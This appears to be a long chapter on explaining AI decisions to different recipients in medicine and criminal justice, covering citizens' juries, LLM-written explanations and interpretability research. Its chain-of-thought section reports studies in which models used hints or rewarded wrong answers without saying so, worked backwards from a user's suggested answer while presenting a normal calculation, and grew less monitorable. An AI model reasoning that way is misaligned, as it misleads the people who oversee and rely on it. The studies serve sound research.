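1. Describe the context: who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, which laws and rights apply, and whether the system needs explanations in order to work, for example to get a safety certificate.
2. Find out what the available technical tools can provide.
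3. Choose what to explain about the system as a whole and about each decision, and give only explanations whose benefits to society exceed their costs.

A hospital could apply this to its X-ray network. The radiologist has a minute or two for each film and can read it herself. The hospital could show her a heat map or a table of how often films with each score turned out to show pneumonia. The map takes time to study, and in the tests by Chapagai and colleagues such maps were a poor guide to false alarms. The table adds one line beside the score. The hospital would probably show her that line and leave the maps to its engineers.

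Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of cost: designing the explanations, losing accuracy, storing records, revealing trade secrets, conflicting with other aims such as privacy, restricting future decisions, and slowing innovation. Some of these are large. Banks give the need for explainability as one reason for not adopting more accurate systems to detect money laundering, although by one estimate existing controls stop less than 1% of criminal transfers. Explaining in detail how such a system works would also help criminals avoid it. But restricting future decisions is a disadvantage only for the decision-maker. A judge's reasons, for example, are useful largely because lawyers can hold her to them in later cases.

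Many of these costs and benefits have no price, so Beaudouin and colleagues suggest scoring them as low, medium or high. The result then depends on who does the scoring. A company pays for an explanation and its customers get most of the benefit, so the company will tend to find the cost too high. Beaudouin and colleagues therefore want regulation, and for risky systems they want an independent body to test the operator's assessment.

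Their method is harder to reconcile with a right to explanation. They look for the explanation that maximises total benefits minus total costs, which could mean denying a few defendants an explanation because the costs to everyone else are too high. They include fundamental rights in their description of the context, but someone who thinks a defendant has a right to reasons will object to weighing that right against costs at all.

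### Time, harm and the chance to check

The explanation a person needs can depend largely on how much time they have. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. After a crash, investigators need more than that warning. They need a detailed record of what each part of the system did, which the driver would have had no time to read.

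The need for explanation also rises with the severity of a possible mistake, and a group of experts advising the European Commission described this relationship as a sliding scale. A smart toaster is at the bottom of the scale because nobody needs an explanation of how it detects that the bread is ready.

How soon someone needs an explanation depends partly on whether the mistake can be undone. If the X-ray network raises a false alarm and the radiologist orders a second test, the patient loses a day and can wait a week to hear what went wrong. A defendant who spends three weeks in jail cannot get them back by winning an appeal, so he needs the explanation before the hearing, when he can still use it to stay out of jail.

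People also need less explanation when they can check the answer themselves. Beaudouin and colleagues suggest that an expert radiologist may recognise when a tool is likely to go wrong, though they add that users tend to become overconfident as a tool improves. Many patients have no such expert. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays in Tanzania, where it is attractive mainly because it works without anyone trained to read the films. Brown and Yamoah say that nobody tells patients that software has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and that patients have no formal way to ask for a human check. If the software misses a case, the patient may go home and infect her family.

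Brown and Yamoah rely on published accounts of these programmes and note that no one has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about such systems. They want patients to be told about the software and to have access to a person who can overrule it. Providing that person is expensive in places that bought the software because they had no radiologists. A laboratory test of the patient's sputum might be a more practical check.

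### What each person needs

The table applies these considerations to the two running cases. It lists what each person needs for their task, which is sometimes more than the law entitles them to.

| Case | Recipient | Task | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | Radiologist | Decide quickly whether this film shows pneumonia | How often films with this score show pneumonia at her hospital; the kinds of film the network reads badly |
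| X-ray | Patient | Accept treatment, refuse it or ask for a second opinion | What the doctor found and why she recommends treatment; whether software read the film, how often it is wrong, and who checked it |
| X-ray | Hospital | Buy, keep, repair or withdraw the network | Error rates on its own films for each scanner and patient group; results of tests for shortcuts |
| X-ray | Regulator | Decide whether the maker may sell the network, and for what use | Trial results, sources of the training data, known failures and plans for monitoring; full access after a serious accident |
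| Release | Judge | Decide today whether to release the defendant | What the score predicts, how often people with this score miss hearings, and what the program leaves out |
| Release | Defendant | Correct errors, argue his case and plan | The facts used about him, the changes that would have altered the result, and how to dispute a fact |
| Release | Defence lawyer | Challenge the score | Everything the defendant gets, the program's error rates for people like him, and a way to rerun it on a changed file |
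| Release | Auditor | Find out whether the program works and treats groups fairly | Inputs, scores and outcomes for thousands of defendants, and the dates of any changes to the program |

The radiologist's row is short because she already has her own method. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* recommends modelling explanations on those doctors already accept in practice, where they look for the best available account of the evidence without expecting a complete one.

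The lawyer's row is long because disputing a score takes more than understanding it. In 2017 a federal court in Texas considered a secret system that Houston's schools used to score teachers. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, the court held that the teachers could not exercise their right to due process without access to information such as the equations and source code, because they needed to reproduce a score to find out whether it was wrong. Few teachers could read source code, but an expert working for them could, and the same applies to a defendant who disputes a score.

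Suppose again that the release program gives a 21-year-old a score of 0.62, where 0.50 or more counts as high risk. The judge might receive this note:

> The program rates this defendant 0.62, which counts as high risk. Of every 100 people with similar scores whom this court released, 35 missed a hearing. The program has no information about how serious the charge is or whether anyone will help him get to court.

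The defendant might receive this one:

> A computer program gave you a high score for the risk that you will miss court. It used your two missed hearings, pending charge and age. Your score would not have been high if you had missed one hearing instead of two, or if you were 27. If the record of your hearings is wrong, your lawyer needs to know now. The judge makes the decision and has to give you her reasons.

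The figure of 35 is invented. The judge gets it because she has to weigh the risk against everything else she knows, while the defendant gets the facts he can dispute or change. His note avoids decimals and technical terms. *The IHI Rochester Report 2022 on Healthcare Informatics Research* similarly says that patients need simpler explanations than practitioners do, with no clinical knowledge assumed.

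### What people say they want

Members of the public weigh accuracy against explanation differently for different decisions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the evidence. They then voted on three imaginary systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert and explained nothing.

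| Decision | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors noted that doctors do not normally explain how they diagnosed a stroke. One group compared getting a kidney match to winning the lottery, because the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came out. Accuracy seemed less important in recruitment, because several applicants might do the job equally well, and feedback could help a rejected applicant do better next time. In the criminal justice case, jurors hoped that an explanation would help offenders change. Some also doubted that any program could predict reoffending, and one wrote that accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective.

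The jurors therefore valued explanations most when the person affected could act on them, which fits Vaassen's argument about planning, and when they doubted that the system was as accurate as claimed. But even in the criminal justice case, 21 of the 36 jurors voted for a system that gave a partial explanation or none.

These votes have weaknesses as a guide to policy. The organisers set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, and Rudin would deny that courts usually face that choice. The jurors also heard from different kinds of witnesses. On the medical cases, they heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people with strokes. On the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but from nobody whom the systems would assess. A former defendant might have changed some votes. And if a defendant has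 a right to reasons, a vote by 36 people who are not facing jail does not remove it.

Participants in a 2022 survey, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, put accuracy first when they were told that more accurate AI is often less explainable and were asked to trade one against the other. Van der Veer and colleagues cite another survey, in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. The physicians were not asked how much accuracy they would give up for it, so the two surveys do not necessarily conflict.

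For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians who read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most of them distrusted the automatic reading that ECG machines already print, and some had learned as students to ignore it. A junior doctor recalled being terrified when the machine reported a serious heart attack that the doctor could not see on the trace.

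The clinicians were much more hopeful about future AI, and most did not mind whether they could understand how it reached an answer as long as it was accurate. They said there was no time in an emergency to reason about a computer's output. One who signs off ECGs in an emergency department said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less." A few wanted explanations, to learn a system's weaknesses or to reassure patients. They were unsure what patients would want, and one had found that explaining results usually made patients more anxious.

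The interviewers defined explainability as fully understanding every step from input to output. A busy doctor could decline that much detail and still want a useful one-sentence explanation. The clinicians also liked the colouring on the part of the trace that the computer had used. One said that it "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". The colours in this study came from explicit rules, so they showed what the algorithm had responded to, but the clinicians seemed to care little whether they did. They might have been equally pleased with a coloured patch that had nothing to do with the output, like the one in the earlier pneumonia example.

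### Explaining the institution behind a system

Clinicians who would accept an unexplained system if it were accurate still need a reason to believe it is accurate. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, think clinicians need an institutional explanation, which covers who built, tested and oversees a system and why the hospital adopted it. It would also cover what the system is for, whose data its developers used, how doctors took part in the design, how well it works in similar clinics, and when its next audit is due. It would include the value judgments in the design, such as how many false alarms the designers accepted to avoid missing one cancer.

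Theunissen and Browning borrow an example from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Patients' trust in surgeons comes from the training, certificates and supervision behind them, not from the consent form, which patients accept because they already have that trust. An accuracy score or a heat map likewise reassures only people who have grounds to trust whoever produced it.

A system's accuracy score may not show how well it will work in a clinic. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred photographs, but in working clinics many photographs were dark, blurred or off centre. The system often could not read these, which made extra work for the nurses. A clinic that knew how Google had tested the system could have expected this problem.

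Such an explanation also goes out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a program from Epic to predict which patients would get worse, though nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. Eight months later the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, and the original reasons for relying on the program no longer applied.

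One of their examples is a second-hand anecdote about a woman whose cancer had gone after gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors pressed her to have another round because a program predicted that it would make a recurrence less likely. They could not tell her how its developers had trained it, which cancers it predicted best, or when anyone had last evaluated it. With those facts she could have judged how much to trust the prediction. She would still have had to decide for herself whether the predicted benefit was worth another round of misery.

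Theunissen and Browning also apply their idea to the pneumonia patients with asthma. A list of important factors would only have repeated the finding that puzzled the doctors, but they could have learned from an institutional explanation that the model's predictions assumed normal care. However, an institution can pass on only what it has found out, and in that project a readable rule was needed to reveal the problem.

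An institutional explanation is also the same for every patient, so a radiologist cannot use it to find out whether the network used a shortcut on the film in front of her. The company that sells the system also has an interest in an explanation that makes it look good. Epic reported much better figures for its sepsis model than outside researchers did. The warnings that the Wisconsin court required in *Loomis* avoid this conflict of interest because the court decided their content. Beaudouin and colleagues describe them as an explanation of the system meant to make judges suitably sceptical.

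### Language models as writers of explanations

Writing a separate note for every recipient takes staff time, but a language model can produce one in seconds. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system of this kind for doctors. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts whether a patient has diabetes, and LIME lists the factors that seem to have mattered most. A language model that can search medical texts then turns these results into plain prose and answers the doctor's questions.

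Language models sometimes write convincing nonsense, so Mannocci and colleagues added a filter. The language model makes its own diagnosis and writes an argument for it, which the doctor sees only if that diagnosis matches the random forest's. In a small preliminary test, the random forest diagnosed about 75% of patients correctly and the language model about 71%, and they agreed on 82%. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, they must have been both right for about 64% of patients and both wrong for about 18%. So about 22% of the explanations that passed the filter (18 out of 82) supported a wrong diagnosis.

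Another problem is that the text that passes gives the language model's reasons for its own diagnosis instead of the random forest's reasons, which may be different. In the published example, both models gave most weight to the patient's high blood glucose, but two models can agree on a diagnosis for different reasons.

Even a true and relevant reason can be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The rules exclude families with net assets above $100,000 and families that own a home suitable to live in, and this family is in both groups. A language model explained that the family's assets were too high, which was true. If the family spent some of its savings and applied again, it would still be refused because of the house.

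The condition for useful advice is simple to state. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, and let C be the set of facts that the explanation mentions. Changing the facts in C can reverse the decision only if

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

which means that C must share at least one fact with every R. Here R₁ contains the assets, R₂ contains the house, and C contains only the assets, so the explanation fails.

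Arunkumar collected more than 140,000 explanations from 20 language models, covering refusals under seven sets of rules for areas such as food assistance, student aid and access to computer files. For refusals with several reasons, the five commercial models mentioned enough facts that changing them could reverse the refusal 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest group of open models. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more separate reasons. In 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, changing the facts mentioned could not have reversed the refusal.

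Checking whether explanations are true does not catch this fault. When Arunkumar asked other language models to rate whether the reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly and could barely distinguish useful explanations from useless ones. The best of these models did very well when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved.

The standard instruction asked for a short note for an audit log, so some omissions may seem unsurprising. Most of the smaller models did better when asked to write to the applicant at any length. But when Arunkumar kept the length limit on three models and changed only the audience, the results hardly changed. Asking for every rule that applied worked better, raising the success rate of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points.

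A note can mention the right facts and still give bad advice. Arunkumar also had a program make exactly the changes that the notes to applicants proposed. Between 8% and 56% of the notes led to approval, depending on the model. Sometimes no advice can work, because the refusal is based on something the applicant cannot change, such as citizenship. An honest note would state this, but the study did not measure how often the notes did.

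The figures come from invented applicants and simplified versions of the rules, so they do not show how often real families get useless advice. But they support Arunkumar's recommendation to work out the reasons from the decision rules first and use the language model only to write them up. When three of the models received the full list of reasons, they mentioned enough facts in 95% of cases on average.

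An opaque network has no list of rules to give a language model that explains its scores. The nearest substitute is a set of results from rerunning the network on changed files. A language model that sees only the defendant's file and score has to guess how the score was reached, and guessing works badly even when rules exist. One of the strongest open models in the study mentioned enough facts in 97% of cases when it could read the rules and in 58% when it could not.

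### Persuasion and conflicting stories

Whoever tailors an explanation to its recipient also decides what the recipient hears, and may want something from them. A hospital could learn which wording gets the most patients to agree to treatment. A doctor might leave out details because they believe these make patients anxious, which is a kinder motive but leaves the patient just as uninformed. Theunissen and Browning warn that a clear explanation can lead people to trust a wrong result, while a confusing one can lead them to reject a correct result. Adjusting an explanation until people accept it is therefore dangerous when the system is wrong.

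One safeguard is for the hospital to test its wording by counting how many patients can correctly state the risks and alternatives afterwards. Counting how many agree to treatment would measure persuasion rather than understanding.

Separate explanations can also contradict each other. Suppose the court tells the 21-year-old that his score was high because he had missed hearings, but tells the auditor that age has more influence than any other factor. If both explanations come up in an appeal, the defendant will reasonably conclude that the court misled him.

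Defenders of tailored explanations can reply that every version should come from one checked record. For the release score, the record would contain the facts entered into the program and their sources, the program's version and error rates, the score and the threshold, and the results of rerunning the program with each important fact changed. Someone other than the writer of the notes would check the record. A note could then omit or simplify parts of the record, but could not add to it.

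Beaudouin and colleagues call stored logs one of the most straightforward ways to explain a decision afterwards, and also one of the costliest. A recorder in a self-driving car might have room for only the last three hours of driving. Logging can also conflict with privacy. European airports that check passports by face recognition generally should not keep the data, so a traveller rejected at the gate may never learn why. These difficulties are smaller in the two running cases, because hospitals already keep X-rays and courts already keep files, and a page of test results would add little to those records.

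An explanation based on a correct record can still mislead by leaving something out. The statement that the family applying for housing received about its assets was true but incomplete. The sample note to the judge similarly omits that the defendant's score would have been below the threshold if he were 27. A judge who thinks young men are unreliable might then count his youth twice, because the score already includes it.

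The writer could follow a rule that no note may omit a fact that would change what its recipient ought to do. But the writer might not foresee that the judge would count age twice. It would be safer to let the recipients see one another's notes, and to let the defence lawyer see the whole record. She would notice that her client's note mentions his age and the judge's does not, and could point this out at the hearing. She could also ask for further reruns. But she could not learn from the record how the network got from her client's file to 0.62.

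## Can the missing steps be recovered from the model?

If a language model had scored the defendant, his lawyer could ask it for its reasons. Engineers could look for the reasons in its internal calculations, and researchers could study many of its scores to learn which cues it relies on. How well these approaches work determines how much of an intuitive decision has to stay unexplained.

### Asking the model

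A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from the prompt and everything it has written so far. The reasoning it writes before answering is called its chain of thought, and this text can help it reach the answer. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 24 may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408.

A model can write reasoning it does not need. If it writes three sentences before naming the capital of France, it would almost certainly have given the same answer without them. Developers train models to imitate human text and to reach right answers, and neither kind of training requires the written reasoning to match the calculation that produced the answer. A model trained on many medical explanations can write a good one for a diagnosis it reached in some other way. It can also do this when a user asks for reasons after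 the answer.

Researchers can seldom compare a model's written reasoning with its internal calculation directly, so they look for inconsistent answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. Some models tended to answer yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The share of pairs with this pattern ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

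### Hints that models used but did not mention

Inconsistent answers reveal only some unfaithful reasoning. In 2023 Miles Turpin and others gave language models a few solved examples before each question, with the options ordered so that the right answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but almost never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning.

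Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a larger test on models trained to reason at length. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), its researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C, and another was an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. They corrected for switches that happened by chance. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left the hint out, so length was not a sign of a more complete explanation.

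The researchers also trained models in settings where the hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to use the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Medical records contain many such hints. Suppose a family doctor writes "probably pneumonia" on a referral, and a language model at the hospital gives the same diagnosis, citing the fever and the cough. If the model relied mostly on the referral, hospital staff will mistake a repetition of the family doctor's opinion for an independent second opinion.

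METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued later in 2025 that these hints were too easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything about it. METR tried hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing to use them, and found that the chain of thought almost always showed when a model had used one.

Both results fit the idea that written reasoning is most trustworthy when a model could not do the task without it. A model probably needs to write out its reasoning to calculate a drug dose in several steps, but probably not to recognise a disease at once from a familiar set of symptoms, so its chain of thought is least reliable for the decisions that most resemble intuition.

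*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research that distinguished faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. A model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor if that reasoning omits an important factor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially less informative to monitors than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

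### Tests on medical and legal questions

A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who hid the steps of models' reasoning on medical questions one at a time. Hiding a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time, and made it better about as often as worse. This suggests that the models mostly reached their answers in some way other than through those steps.

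The 10% figure probably understates how much the reasoning matters. Suppose one step notes that a patient is coughing up rust-coloured phlegm and another that her X-ray shows a solid patch in one lung. If either is enough for the model to answer "pneumonia", hiding only one won't change the answer, but hiding both would. The experiment was small and used only multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes get the answer by ruling out the other options.

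According to the same review, a model can give complete and correct reasoning that did not cause its answer. If a hospital has doctors grade a model's explanations, the grades would therefore measure the quality of the justification, and a high average would not be evidence of faithfulness.

In law, *JPO* (2026) describes a system that predicts criminal judgments and writes out its reasoning. Its developers had a "teacher" model write explanations for a "student" model to learn from. The teacher was given the real judgment in each case, and in early experiments it argued backwards from that judgment. The developers then instructed it to reason forwards from the facts. The student's sentencing predictions improved and responded more consistently to changes in the facts.

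To measure this, legal experts edited one decisive fact in each of 500 test cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should change. The system's good results mainly show that its predictions depend on the right facts. The developers also count them as evidence that its written reasoning drives its predictions, but a network that wrote nothing could pass the test by giving a longer prison sentence whenever the quantity of drugs went up. The results would be useful to a judge, but they would not show whether the system's written reasoning was faithful.

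*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) uses a test closer to what a lawyer needs. When a model cites a legal authority in its reasoning, such as a contract clause, the researchers alter that authority and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model concludes that a tenant may keep a dog because clause 12 allows pets. If the researchers change clause 12 to forbid pets and the model still gives the same answer, it did not rely on the clause. They also take measurements inside the model to track when it settles on an answer. They contrast their approach with an earlier one that used formal logic to check whether a model's stated reasoning supports its conclusion. An argument can pass that check even if the model decided first and found the clause afterwards.

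### Tracing a calculation inside the model

Measurements inside a model do not depend on what it writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

1. They train a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using millions of "features". Only a few features are active at once, which makes them easier to understand than the model's own units.
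2. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature that responds to numbers ending in 5, for example, gets that label.
3. For one prompt, a program works out how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and draws the result as a graph.
4. They test the graph by suppressing or strengthening some of these features in the original model and seeing whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

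When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two parallel calculations. One roughly estimates the total, in the low nineties. The other works out that the last digit is 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as taught in school.

The model's explanation is a good justification, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it is a false account of how the model did the calculation. The model apparently learned to add by doing arithmetic and to explain addition from texts in which people explain it.

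In a medical example, the researchers told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain under her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea and high blood pressure. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should check for, and the model suggested problems with her vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can affect sight, were active inside the model, although it did not mention a diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

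Here the researchers recovered a step that was missing from the output and showed by experiment that it affected the answer. A doctor could use such a step because she can judge whether preeclampsia fits the patient's symptoms. However, the model reached this step by recognition too. The graph shows that high blood pressure and pregnancy helped activate the preeclampsia features, but not why the model weights those findings as it does.

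The same method can catch unfaithful reasoning as it happens. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round the result down, which it could not do accurately on its own. Without a hint, it stated a value for the cosine, although the researchers found no sign that it had calculated one. When the user said they had got 4, the graph showed the model working backwards from 4 to find a cosine that would give that answer. It then wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4, which would look like an ordinary calculation to someone reading only the chain of thought.

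### Words that a model has ready but does not write

Tracing one answer takes a lot of work, so researchers have also developed methods whose results are simpler to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is ready to use at a given moment, including words it never writes.

At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers, h. A small change to h will make some words more likely later in the text and others less likely. The researchers measured these effects on a thousand varied texts and averaged them into a table of numbers, J. To read a new state, they calculate

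scores = W × J × h

where W is the table the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every word. (The full formula also rescales the numbers.) The words with the highest scores are the reading. Averaging matters because in any one text a state may raise the chance of a word for some accidental reason.

The readings often contain conclusions that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed a protein's raw sequence, the lens listed words for its biological function. When given computer code, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed this part of the model's activity, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it did poorly on problems that required several steps of internal reasoning.

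They compare this with the difference between the thoughts people can report and the much larger amount of processing they cannot. The comparison concerns only what information the model can put into words and reason with. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

A court could use such a tool to check a model's written opinion. Suppose a language model recommends detention and cites the defendant's two missed hearings, but the lens keeps listing "young" as the model reads his file. An engineer could suppress that word's direction in the model's state and see whether the recommendation changes to release.

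### What the internal methods miss

The absence of "young" from the list would prove much less than its presence. Gurnee and colleagues describe their lens as approximate and incomplete, and it misses most of what a model represents. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic version also detects only concepts that the model writes as a single token, and medical terms such as "preeclampsia" usually take several. The researchers have extended the method to some longer words and phrases.

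The model can still make simple, automatic inferences when the researchers suppress what the lens reads, so a quick judgment may never pass through that part of the model. If so, the tool would work better for deliberate reasoning than for the intuitive decisions that most need explaining. The X-ray network poses a more basic problem, because it outputs only a number and has no words for a lens to list.

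The tracing method of Lindsey and colleagues has different gaps. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes. The second network does not copy the original perfectly, so some of the calculation is missing from every graph. People also choose the labels, and a feature labelled "problems with vision" may respond to something broader. At the time, a researcher needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, so a hospital could do this after a death but not for every patient.

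An outside expert also needs access to the model's weights. Anthropic can examine its own models this way, but a defendant's lawyer may only be able to send questions to a company's system. She would then have to rely on the company's account or persuade a court to order an independent examination.

### Sex in a photograph of the retina

Researchers can also study a network as they would an expert who has a good record but can't explain their decisions. Psychologists identified the cues the neonatal nurses used by proposing possible cues and testing them, and the same approach works for cues that no person has ever used.

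In 2018 Ryan Poplin and others at Google showed that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It scored 0.97 on the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Eye doctors could not do this and knew of no visible difference between men's and women's eyes. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports a similar network that clinicians built without writing code. It scored 0.93 on the same measure. On photographs from another eye clinic, it correctly identified the patient's sex for 85% of healthy eyes, but only 69% of those with disease in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. This suggested that the network used the fovea but did not show how.

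Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network and looked for specific cues using heat maps and images that a program had altered to look more male or more female to the network. The program tended to give the "male" images thick, tube-like shapes and a more prominent optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses that they could test by measurement, such as that men's blood vessels have more branches.

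They then tested the hypotheses on photographs the network had never seen. Nine held up in a set of 100 images, and five of those held up again in another 400. In men, the vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

In the first set, men's optic discs were clearly larger than women's, and the chance of seeing such a big difference by luck was less than 1 in 10,000. In the second set, the difference almost vanished. Doctors reading a report based only on the first set would have learned a cue that doesn't work.

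Delavari and colleagues' heat maps were partly based on guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues found produced the same maps for trained and random networks. This did less harm than it would in a clinic, because Delavari and colleagues used the maps only as a source of ideas. A misleading map would lead only to a failed hypothesis.

Finally, they tried to teach the cues to 26 eye doctors and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. Each person picked the man's eye in each of 100 pairs of photographs. After about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation about the cues and 50 practice pairs with the right answers shown, each person judged another 100 pairs. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The doctors' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the others' rose from 52.0% to 66.2%.

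The doctors' experience gave them no advantage, and Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on people who sort day-old chicks by sex. Once researchers had identified and explained a simple visual difference, beginners quickly did as well as professionals at a job that had seemed to require years of practice. In such tasks, finding the cue may be harder than learning to see it.

### How much of the network's skill they recovered

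The network in this study was much weaker than Google's, because the researchers had only a few thousand images to train it with and Google had about 1.8 million. It scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another, so people who picked the right eye 66% of the time did almost as well as the network. Delavari and colleagues think this is consistent with those people having learned all they could from the network.

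The people and the network could have reached equal scores using different cues, just as two students can each get 66% on an exam by answering different questions correctly. To test this, the researchers could have checked whether people and the network made mistakes on the same eyes. They also could have edited photographs to lengthen the vessels and measured whether the network's score rose. They did establish that the five differences exist and that people improved after training. Some of the improvement may have come from the practice pairs, since people who get feedback on 50 examples can pick up cues without being told about them. A group that practised without hearing about the cues would have shown how much the descriptions added.

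Most of what the stronger networks use is still unknown. Another team, led by Yamashita, combined about 40 retinal measurements in a formula that classified 77.9% of patients correctly, while the best networks are nearly perfect. Some of those measurements may also be false positives, because the team tested them all on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), Ipek Oruç, who led the study with the 14 hypotheses, expects that there are more differences to discover.

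Doctors don't need a photograph of the retina to learn a patient's sex. The researchers chose this task because the right answer is in every medical record, and they hope to find signs of diseases such as Alzheimer's in the same way. The right answer will often be harder to get for a disease, and a network trained on records of disease may learn shortcuts, some of which could still work when it is tested on new patients.

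### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Chess is a cleaner test because it involves no hospital marks or badly kept records. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that were new to strong players and teach those players the ideas.

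They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. To find one, they compared the moves AlphaZero planned to play with worse alternatives it had considered. They then looked for the direction v that made

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

as small as possible, on condition that the planned line scored higher along v than the alternatives. Keeping the sum small forces most of the numbers in v to zero, which leaves only what the concept needs.

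Most directions found this way were useless for teaching. The researchers kept only those that captured something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. Another program also had to be able to learn the concept from a few examples and then choose better moves.

The researchers tested the method on known concepts from a collection of chess puzzles. When they shifted the network's internal numbers slightly in a concept's direction, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles that depended on that concept. This shows that the direction affects what the network does, which is evidence the study of the retina lacks.

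Four grandmasters, the highest-ranked class of chess players, then took part in the teaching experiment. They first solved puzzles chosen to illustrate three or four new concepts each. Next they saw AlphaZero's planned moves for the same puzzles, and afterwards they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The reported percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
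|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

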